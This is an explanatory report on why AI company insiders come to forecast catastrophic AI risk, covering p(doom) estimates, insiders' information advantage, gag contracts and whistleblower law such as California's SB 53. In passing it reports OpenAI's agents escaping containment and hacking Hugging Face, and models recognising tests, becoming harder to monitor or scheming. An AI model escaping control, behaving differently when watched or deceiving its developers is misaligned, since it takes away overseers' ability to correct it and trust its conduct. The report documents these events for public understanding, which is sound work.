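# Why some AI insiders come to see a high risk of catastrophe, and how far outsiders should believe them

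## What does it mean for an AI insider to become a doomer?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. He added that senior colleagues soften their words for the press and admit their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent.

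It is not uncommon for people in the AI industry to resign with a warning (Fortune, 2026), but this time two current employees publicly confirmed parts of the warning. Such statements raise the questions of whether insiders worry because of something they have seen at AI companies, and whether outsiders who have not seen it should worry too.

### Terms

An insider is a current or former employee of a frontier AI company, or an outsider to whom such a company has given confidential access. Frontier companies train frontier models, the most capable general AI models in existence at a given time, released or not. Insiders differ from other people in having nonpublic information, meaning facts about a company's models, methods, plans or conduct that nobody has published when the insider learns them. This advantage ends once the facts are published. If an employee learns something in March and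 the company publishes it in a safety report in June, the employee knew it three months before the public.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, distinguishes existential from catastrophic risk by whether humanity can recover. In the chapter, a disaster that strikes around a tenth of the world's population is catastrophic, and it becomes existential if humanity can never regain what it lost. People can therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for instance if AI systems hold power permanently but leave them alive.

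Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when they cannot check its work. For present chatbots, the word means training that gradually reduces unwanted outputs. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use it only for whether the goals of autonomous future systems fit the long-run flourishing of humankind. They claim there is a consensus that today's standard method, training on human feedback, will not scale to that task. One of the two works they cite for this consensus is Hubinger's. The difference between these uses explains how Hubinger could write, within a few lines, that the risk from present models is low and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

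Hubinger expects superintelligence to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human work. If each generation arrives before people can study the last, they lose the chance to notice and correct a fault. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him naming this as his worry. Coxon said on CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that current models might do great damage to infrastructure but are not intelligent enough to cause extinction. So neither man claims to have seen a system that could end humanity, and both are forecasting from systems they have seen and take to be its predecessors.

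### Why p(doom) figures rarely compare

Forecasts of this kind usually reach the public as a p(doom), a person's stated probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand in online forums and spread widely in 2023. People who use it disagree about which outcomes count as doom. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes it as the probability that AI "kills us all". Growiec and Prettner say it typically means human extinction within the 21st century, while Grey and Segerie also include permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation.

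Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, and the next ten years are part of the century. For any one person with consistent beliefs, then:

P(extinction by 2036) ≤ P(extinction by 2100) ≤ P(existential catastrophe by 2100)

These numbers can differ widely. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, published a set of estimates, including three that could each be taken as his p(doom). He gave a 46 percent chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, and a 20 percent chance that most humans die within those same ten years, with takeover accounting for only 11 of the 20 points.

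Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, disappears when their estimates are compared for roughly the same outcome. Grey and Segerie put Christiano's 46 percent and Hinton's 10–20 percent in the same list, though they warn that definitions and time frames differ. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Hinton's number as the chance of human extinction. Christiano's closest estimate is a 20 percent chance that most humans die.

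Estimates can also seem to agree when they cover different periods. Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and his own 10–20 percent sounds close to Hubinger's "above 10 percent". But Hubinger's number covers one decade, and Axios reports Hinton's without a time limit. If Hinton's range covers all future time, its lower end rules out a risk above 10 percent in the next ten years alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". He gave neither a defined outcome nor a date, so his figure can't be placed on the scale.

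Conditions shift the numbers as well. Growiec and Prettner distinguish p(doom) from p(doom | TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, which in their usage means AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Leaving other routes aside, the two are related by

P(doom) ≈ P(TAI) × P(doom | TAI)

Someone who thinks transformative AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by some date, and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does, can honestly report the risk as 10 percent, or as 20 percent if they assume it arrives. Assumptions about prevention matter even more. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15 percent overall, and at around 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent it.

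The figures are also imprecise. Christiano asked readers to treat his as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. According to Axios, a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while the public hears something like an aircraft maker's estimate that its next plane will crash. Hubinger's "above 10 percent" is best read as a claim that extinction soon is a real possibility, and little should be inferred from the difference between his 10 and someone else's 15.

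### The label

"Doomer" is an informal and often dismissive word for someone who thinks an AI-caused existential catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh other concerns. Growiec and Prettner use it neutrally, for people who expect superintelligent AI to take over the world's key decisions, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result. But TechTarget found that people use it more often as an insult than as a name for themselves. Summarising an interview with Jasmine Sun, who studies the people building AI as an anthropologist might, Qureshi calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label.

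Amodei shows how little the word "doomer" depends on a person's estimate of the risk. His estimate is 25 percent, yet he told an interviewer in July 2025 that he gets "very angry" when people call him a doomer, according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. In the same interview he dismissed as "nonsense" the argument of some doomers that nobody can build AI safely. He objected to the implication that he wants to hold AI back ("He wants to slow things down") and does not see the technology's benefits.

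People who share the alarm also disagree about what to do. At a picnic in a San Francisco park between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, Marketplace met a protester who wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development and a researcher who regards safety as an engineering problem. The researcher thinks today's hacking incidents are reason enough to slow the race, without invoking the end of the world.

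Whether AI risk dominates a person's other concerns depends on how much they care about the outcome as well as how probable they think it is. Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low probability of extinction would justify heavy spending on safety, so a reader who accepts their model could come to put AI risk first at a p(doom) of 2 percent. An employee can likewise become a doomer without learning anything new about AI, by starting to take seriously a probability they already accepted.

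### A high estimate and a rising one

Saying that an insider *became* a doomer implies that their estimate of the risk rose, but most public statements give only their estimate at one point in time. Hubinger's post includes his estimate for September 2026 but not the one he held before he joined Anthropic, and without that nobody can tell how much his years there changed his mind. Someone who put the risk at 20 percent both when they joined a company and when they left was already a doomer when they arrived, so what they saw inside did not make them one.

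Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Some of his worry therefore came before anything he saw at Anthropic, though it may have grown out of his time at OpenAI. His views seem to have changed more narrowly at Anthropic, where he came to think that even a company with that reputation cannot pursue superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

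Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, did describe a change in his thinking. According to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), he posted a few hours before Coxon that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, and that he was not sure. His post is milder than Hubinger's and contains no probability or prediction of extinction. But because it describes a change, it is more useful than Hubinger's for judging whether working inside a lab alters people's minds.

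The size of a change in someone's estimate also matters. If Christiano's answer can vary between 33 and 66 percent from one day to the next, a move from 10 to 15 percent over a year of employment may be noise. A change of job, a resignation or a new recommendation is often better evidence of a change of mind than two percentages are.

### Three claims in one question

Anyone who asks why insiders become doomers assumes that insiders know more than outsiders, that they worry more, and that what they know causes the worry. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Employees might hold important secrets and worry no more than anyone else, or they might worry more because worried people apply for the jobs.

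Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* argues that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they see models that the public does not. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the coverage of Coxon and Hubinger hardly asked where their claims came from and assumed that the makers of a technology know best. Both have a point. Early access to a model gives insiders real knowledge of that model, but whether AI causes human extinction also depends on how governments react and how well societies withstand attack, and AI companies have no obvious private data on either. Two records would help to settle how large the insiders' knowledge advantage is: a list of facts that companies knew before the public did, showing how much earlier they knew each one, and a comparison of insiders' and outsiders' forecasts on the same near-term questions.

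Finding out whether insiders are more worried than outsiders requires surveys that ask both groups the same question, about one outcome by one date, and that get answers from people who would never post on X. Coxon's account of private fear covers more people than the three Anthropic researchers who spoke publicly that week, as does the Axios report that dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly spooked over several months. But neither draws on a representative sample, because Coxon heard from the colleagues he talked to and Axios heard from people who talk to reporters.

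The causal claim is the hardest to test. The best evidence would come from following the same people before and after they gain access, particularly outsiders who see confidential material while their employer, friends and income stay the same. Another approach is to compare colleagues who have seen different amounts. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, offered something like this when he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This could be because senior staff presumably see more. But it could also be because they joined earlier, when Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees with an emphasis on safety, would have drawn mostly people who were already worried.

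Two other facts count against the simple explanation that inside information turns people into doomers. First, people without privileged access had already reached equally grim conclusions. Prospect cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* of 2014 and the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Second, the evidence that Coxon and Hubinger cited in their posts was mostly public already, namely the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic's own risk report, and the company's statement that self-improvement was coming faster than it had expected. They may also have relied on secret facts, but their posts do not show that they did. If inside information does drive these opinions, good news should make some insiders less worried, so insiders whose risk estimates fell are as relevant as those whose estimates rose.

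### What an insider can have seen

Inside evidence about *capabilities* concerns what unreleased models can do, how quickly they improve and how much of the research they do themselves. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge amount of data, so this evidence was the closest to his job. He wrote that systems able to "hack anything" were coming soon and that progress was not slowing. Such evidence mainly indicates how soon powerful systems will arrive, and does not by itself imply doom. Amodei told his interviewer he was one of the most bullish people about how fast capabilities will improve, and he based both his hopes for medicine and his fears on that expectation.

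Evidence about *alignment* concerns whether models pursue what their developers intend, and whether the developers can tell. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports him saying that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that models recognising when they are being tested had become a routine part of the work. Such a model may behave well in a test and differently elsewhere, so a clean result is weaker evidence of alignment than it used to be. Hubinger's statement that there is no plan yet for superintelligence also concerns alignment. Staff in his position are well placed to know that no plan exists, while an outsider who hasn't seen one can only suspect it.

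Evidence about *conduct* concerns what a company does when safety would slow it down or cost it money. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, but his testimony about conduct is weaker than that claim suggests. He said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and he had been there for only four months. He was concerned that a company under pressure to race will "have to cut corners" later, which is a prediction rather than an observation. He also told WIRED that colleagues at Anthropic speak of the next year or two as "crunch time" for humanity. Outsiders can learn from this how the people making the decisions see their own position, which helps in guessing what they will do under pressure, but it isn't evidence about the models.

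## What do people inside AI companies know that others do not, and what may they say?

Coxon and Hubinger relied mostly on evidence that anyone could look up, so readers had to guess how much more they had seen. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even when they can't be trusted, has tried to estimate what insiders know beyond the public record. He does not work for a frontier company, but he often talks to people who do. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), which he drafted and his co-author Anders edited, he guesses that a job at such a company would currently teach him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future.

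### The crystal ball

Shlegeris imagines choosing between a crystal ball that shows him everything he will know n months from now and a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information its employees normally get. He asks how large n would have to be for the two to be equally useful for learning things that help make AI go well.

Shlegeris is claiming only that two different sets of facts are worth about the same to him. An employee learns some things that the public will hear next week, some that it will hear next year and some that it will never hear. The crystal ball would show what every company and university was about to publish, including rival companies whose plans the employee cannot see. His answer therefore does not mean that the companies are 2.5 months ahead of everyone else.

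Someone who could see 2.5 months ahead on 1 July 2026 would have known about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents before it happened, and about Coxon's resignation two months early. That is a real advantage, but few people who follow AI have gone from calm to terrified in the past 2.5 months.

The estimate is also specific to Shlegeris, who hears industry rumours and is occasionally in conversations where researchers tell him things that sound like leaks of important secrets. Someone who relies on newspapers knows less and would need a larger n.

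He is not very sure of the number, which rests on conversations, and he would like somebody to do a proper survey. He writes that the company staff he asked gave a similar median answer, but he doesn't say how many he asked or how he chose them. The staff's answers arguably deserve more weight than his own, because they have seen the private information and he cannot judge the importance of secrets he doesn't know. But staff who talk to an outside safety researcher may not be typical of their colleagues.

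### Alignment and conduct first, algorithms last

Shlegeris ranks knowledge of alignment work and company conduct above knowledge of what models can do, and that above knowledge of algorithms. The ranking depends on how much a fact matters for safety and how well companies keep it secret.

Employees know much more than outsiders about how companies align their current models, which faults turn up and what staff do about them. The main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Very little is public about how frontier companies carry out character training or combine safety training with reinforcement learning. An outsider would want those details to judge whether a model might end up scheming, which means pretending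 to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

Readers who replied to Shlegeris disagreed about how secret character training is. One wondered why companies would guard it, since it seems less valuable to competitors than methods that make models more capable, and the moral case for publishing it is stronger. Another said it is already fairly open, because OpenAI writes about the document that sets out how its models should behave and Anthropic has published work on its models' characters. Both could be right if companies publish their aims and some of their research but not exactly how they train a commercial model.

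Insiders also know how their colleagues behave, which is not strictly secret. Shlegeris would like to know how people at a company react to evidence of misalignment and whether they would make good decisions under pressure. Employees learn this by working with one another, so outsiders can't easily find it out and a company could not simply publish it. The knowledge is also mostly limited to one company, so somebody who has spent years at OpenAI knows little about how Google DeepMind's managers would behave in a crisis.

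Knowledge of capabilities ranks lower because it now becomes public fairly quickly. In the past, outsiders sometimes waited months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris would have liked to know during that time that the model was more intelligent than one might have expected. OpenAI also kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. A reasoning model writes out a chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Shlegeris counts the ten months from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name Q*, to the release in September 2024. More recently, Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos Preview about one month after it began using the model internally. It had not yet released the model when Shlegeris wrote.

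Shlegeris thinks competition now forces companies to release models soon after testing them, so employees no longer learn about capabilities much faster than outsiders do. His cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because he measures the delay in two ways. For GPT-4 and o1 he measures how long outsiders waited to use the model, but for Mythos, which had not yet been released, he measures how long they waited to read test results. One of his readers also argued that people learn less from passive access to a lab's information than from running their own experiments. If so, outsiders who can only read published scores still learn much less than employees, who can test the model on whatever worries them.

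Algorithms come last because Shlegeris doubts that companies have many secrets that matter for safety. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. The gap should be wider if the leading companies had many secret techniques. Secret techniques may also be irrelevant to risk. He thinks none of the publicly known changes in model architecture since GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, is important for understanding alignment.

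He allows some exceptions. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between model size and training data for a given computing budget, before Google DeepMind published them. Knowing these laws would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. He also believes that OpenAI staff knew well before others that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. Knowing this would have reassured some outsiders, because a scenario by the researcher Josh Clymer depended partly on such gains.

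The argument from open-weight models is the weakest part of the ranking. Shlegeris notes that their developers probably trained them partly on the outputs of closed models, which hides how far behind the developers' own methods are. One reader had the impression that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public, and that far more leaks from one lab to another than to open developers. This reader could not reconcile that with the small performance gap between open and closed models, unless copying from closed models explains more than Shlegeris allows or the secrets don't matter much. Another reader thought the gap was misleading, because open developers concentrate on coding and computer use and are more likely to have test questions in their training data.

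### What employees cannot see

AI companies compartmentalize sensitive work, so employees do not know all of their company's secrets. Shlegeris, a well-connected outsider, guesses that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between his own and the chief executive's. A junior employee and a chief executive who disagree about the risk may therefore be relying on different facts.

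Employees also have no inside information about rival companies, beyond rumour. Some companies track these rumours well, and Shlegeris says he often gets great gossip about one company from friends at another. But gossip also misleads people. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train models to reason in chains of thought. Limited knowledge of rivals matters for forecasts of catastrophe because the danger depends on the least careful company near the frontier as well as on the forecaster's own employer.

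Insiders can be wrong even about their own products. The reception of ChatGPT in 2022 surprised the people who built it. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies. One of Shlegeris's readers suggested that working at an AI company can make such errors more likely, because staff who are sure they have the secret to some capability may ignore outside research, just as established firms have often dismissed start-ups.

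Another reader thought Shlegeris had left out an advantage of insiders. People inside labs work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will work, so they have a rough picture of what may come long before there is a model to release. Many of the ideas fail, so this early knowledge is noisy, but the reader still found it far more informative than what people post on Twitter. It could help explain why some employees sound confident about systems that do not exist yet.

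### Does the information change minds?

Shlegeris knows some employees who have moderately changed their views on misalignment risk because of what they learned about how their companies train models and handle alignment problems. Other researchers at frontier companies told him the confidential information had not changed their views much. He does not say whether the first group became more or less worried, and he gives no numbers.

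This evidence is weak, but it bears directly on whether inside knowledge leads people to see a high risk of catastrophe, and it suggests the effect is modest. It also fits the ranking, since the people who did change their views cited alignment practice rather than an astonishing unreleased model.

If insiders were more worried than outsiders only because they had seen the next model, outsiders should become equally worried within months, once they could use it too. A difference that lasted for years would need another explanation. Insiders might know details of alignment training that companies never publish, or these jobs might attract people who are more inclined to worry about AI.

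### Why the gap may widen

Shlegeris expects employees' knowledge advantage to shrink in the short term, because competition leaves companies less time to keep a finished model private. OpenAI could keep GPT-4 to itself for seven months when it had a large lead, but he doubts it could wait that long now.

Shlegeris expects the opposite if AI systems begin to speed up AI research substantially. A company whose models help it pull ahead faces less pressure to release them. It can use its best systems internally to build their successors while selling the public weaker ones. Companies may also sell finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which reveal less about how the underlying model works. He also thinks gossip might dry up.

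The same delay would then also conceal more. Research acceleration is the factor by which AI progress at a company runs faster than it did in an earlier period, so roughly:

progress hidden from outsiders = delay × research acceleration

If research runs four times as fast, a delay of 2.5 months hides ten months of progress at the old pace. If the company also begins to hold models back for six months, outsiders miss two years' worth. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why Shlegeris does not treat his 2.5-month figure as a fixed measure of how far behind outsiders are. He worries that much outside research would be irrelevant by the time it appeared, and that companies might make irreversible decisions before the public could be heard.

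Regulation, or demands from employees after a visible accident, could instead make companies more open. He thinks he currently learns enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, but he fears that companies will be most secretive when the information matters most.

### Contracts that kept insiders quiet

An insider who wants to convince the public needs to show evidence, most of which is confidential. Two kinds of agreement have restricted what employees may say. Confidentiality agreements cover facts, such as test results or training methods, and non-disparagement agreements cover criticism, even if it reveals nothing secret.

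OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement. According to TIME, William Saunders, a safety researcher who resigned in February 2024, signed one to keep the right to sell his shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left that April after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly. He refused to sign, believing this would cost him millions of dollars in equity.

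After Vox published a story on these terms, OpenAI said it would not take back equity from employees who criticised it. It also told Saunders that it did not intend to enforce his agreement. He still thought speaking to TIME was a risk, because he might never be able to access vested equity worth millions.

Kokotajlo's refusal is stronger evidence of sincerity than most public warnings, because he thought it would cost him a great deal of money. It does not show that he was right about the risk. OpenAI's retreat let former employees give their opinions, but not reveal the facts behind them. In many public warnings, therefore, an insider states a conclusion but withholds any evidence that is still secret.

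### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo, Saunders and eleven other current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Of the five current employees, the four at OpenAI signed anonymously and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Geoffrey Hinton and fellow AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

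The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how adequate their protective measures are, and how large the risks of different kinds of harm are. They added that companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society. Shlegeris later ranked knowledge about protective measures highest. But the signatories did not describe the information or claim that outsiders would be more frightened if they saw it. They complained that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so.

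The signatories asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms and stop using equity to punish critics. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for staff to be free to criticise the technology openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. They accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one existed.

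Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected on X that safety work depends on colleagues keeping one another's confidences, and called the letter "a massive crack in that foundation". His worry has some merit, because a company that expects leaks may tell fewer of its own staff about dangerous findings, leaving fewer people able to object to a bad decision. TIME replied that this argument depends partly on leaders being responsible, which recent events at OpenAI had called into question.

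Ordinary whistleblower law did little for the signatories because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and few laws governed frontier AI in 2024. An employee who thought a lawful training run might end in disaster had no illegal act to report.

### What California now requires

California has since partly changed this with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to manage their own risks and disclose the evidence, while letting government check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy.

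The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a large developer must disclose the following:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The company's framework for managing catastrophic risk | The public | Reviewed at least yearly |
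| Summary of risk assessments for a new model | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models in internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Critical safety incidents | The same office, exempt from public records law | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

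The public therefore learns about a model by the time of its release, but only a few officials receive summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, which are the models most likely to matter if Shlegeris is right about the future. Legislators originally meant to make the internal assessments public, but late amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

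Most reportable incidents involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The exception is that a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the catastrophic risk is materially greater. From January 2027 the state must also produce annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed and on whistleblowers' disclosures, with the details anonymised and combined.

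Outsiders can see when an AI company hasn't published a safety document, but they will struggle to tell whether a published one is misleading. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control, and that its latest releases might have broken SB 53, California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the state's attorney general can sue over such a breach, for up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would probably need help from someone inside the company to find out whether a published assessment leaves out the worst results.

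### Whom the law protects

SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to silence "covered employees" or retaliating against them when they report a catastrophic danger. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public, they may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

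Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter. This meets part of what the Right to Warn signatories asked for. The legal research group LawAI points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that companies can probably still work out who made an anonymous report, and that the law does not forbid them from trying.

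LawAI sees a large gain in a less dramatic provision that lets any employee, covered or not, report a breach of SB 53 itself. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so staff can for the first time safely tell the authorities that a company's public safety claims are untrue.

But LawAI also finds many gaps. Courts could read "covered employee" to include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although companies often use them to test models for dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) also criticises late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause a billion dollars in damage. LawAI fears that employees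 will stay silent because they cannot calculate whether a novel danger meets that threshold. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though a whistleblower can also sue for damages.

Most importantly, SB 53 does not explicitly protect anyone who takes a warning to the public. Coxon, for example, posted his on X. He also may not have counted as a covered employee, since he trained models, and his forecast was about the whole industry, which is hard to present as a specific danger from one company's activities. If he had had secret evidence for that forecast, the law might have helped him take it to the attorney general, but not publish it.

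### Other states and Congress

New York and Illinois have passed similar frontier AI laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. On 17 September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, urged AI workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct, according to Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). Her office already takes complaints through a confidential portal. In November she set up a unit to enforce the state's AI safety laws, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports.

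No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. It would protect current employees, former employees and contractors, including when they report a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it quickly through the Senate by unanimous consent, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November.

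Other federal proposals could replace the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require incident reports and outside reviews. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would also move the subject of the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but at the start of December it was unclear what shape their AI legislation would take (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Unless Grassley's bill becomes law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce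 it.

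## Which insiders grew more worried, and what reasons do they give?

Most insiders who have publicly warned of catastrophe revealed few secrets, so gaps in whistleblower law mattered less to them than one might expect. They based their arguments on events in the news or on their employers' behavior. The nine people below had very different kinds of access. A dash means the person did not mention an earlier view when giving the warning.

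| Insider and access | When | Earlier view | Later view | Main reason given | Does it rest on nonpublic information? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, researcher at Google | Left May 2023 | AI smarter than people is 30–50 years away or more | 10–20% chance of extinction | Faster progress than he expected | Hardly |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher at OpenAI | Left April 2024 | Human-level AI might arrive in 2050 | 70% chance of catastrophe | Lost confidence in OpenAI | Partly |
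| Jan Leike, co-head of a safety team at OpenAI | Left May 2024 | – | No figure | Safety research lacked support | Yes, until he described it |
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic | Left February 2026 | – | No figure | Pressure to set values aside | Unclear, as he gave no examples |
| Alex Turner, safety researcher at Google DeepMind | Left June 2026 | – | 25% p(doom) | Google's Pentagon contract | Perhaps, about the contract |
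| Jacob Coxon, pretraining researcher at OpenAI, then Anthropic | Left September 2026 | – | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | The race, and models that are harder to monitor | Mostly not |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic | Spoke September 2026, stayed | – | Over 10% chance of extinction within a decade | No plan for superintelligence | Partly |
| Paul Christiano, formerly at OpenAI, now on its board | Spoke September 2026 | 22% chance of AI takeover (2023) | "Meaningful risk" of losing control very soon | Rapid acceleration | He cited none |
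| Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute | Spoke September 2026 | – | About 50% chance of extinction | Companies won't slow down | He cited none |

The table doesn't show anyone's probability for the same outcome both before and after they gained access. Hinton and Kokotajlo changed their forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive, which is different from changing an estimate of how likely it is to kill people. Most of the others explained why they were worried but not how worried they used to be, so it is hard to tell how much their worry grew, if it did.

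### Faster progress than they expected

Hinton explained his change of mind more fully than most. When he resigned from Google after a decade there, he told The New York Times that he no longer believed AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away. In interviews that month, he attributed the change to two systems. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had expected to take much longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to him to contain far more knowledge than any one person has, although he thought it had only about a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

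Hinton concluded that if a program can store more knowledge in fewer connections, its way of learning may be better than the brain's. Many copies of a digital model can also study different material and pool what they learn by combining the changes to their parameters, while people have to share knowledge slowly by talking and writing. He came to think that machines might soon overtake people, and he knew of no reliable way to control something more intelligent than its makers.

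Hardly any of this was secret. Google published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022, and from March 2023 anybody who paid for ChatGPT could use GPT-4. Hinton may have seen PaLM a little early, but a professor with no ties to Google could have made the same argument. Hinton said he left Google so he could speak freely about the dangers, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved in the same direction while he was at OpenAI. Before he joined in 2022, he had predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work, might arrive in 2050. In June 2024 he told The New York Times that there was a 50 percent chance of it by 2027. He also gave a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, which includes outcomes short of extinction. OpenAI had asked him to forecast AI progress,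 so he had good reason to use whatever the company knew. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out while he was there, and many outsiders also shortened their forecasts, so we can't tell how much his would have changed if he had only read the news.

Many more insiders seem to have become worried in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face. Nine people told The New York Times that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed companies were building AI too fast. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, also quotes Roy Bahat, who runs the investment firm Bloomberg Beta. He said that sober researchers who had prided themselves on being even-handed now sounded "terrified".

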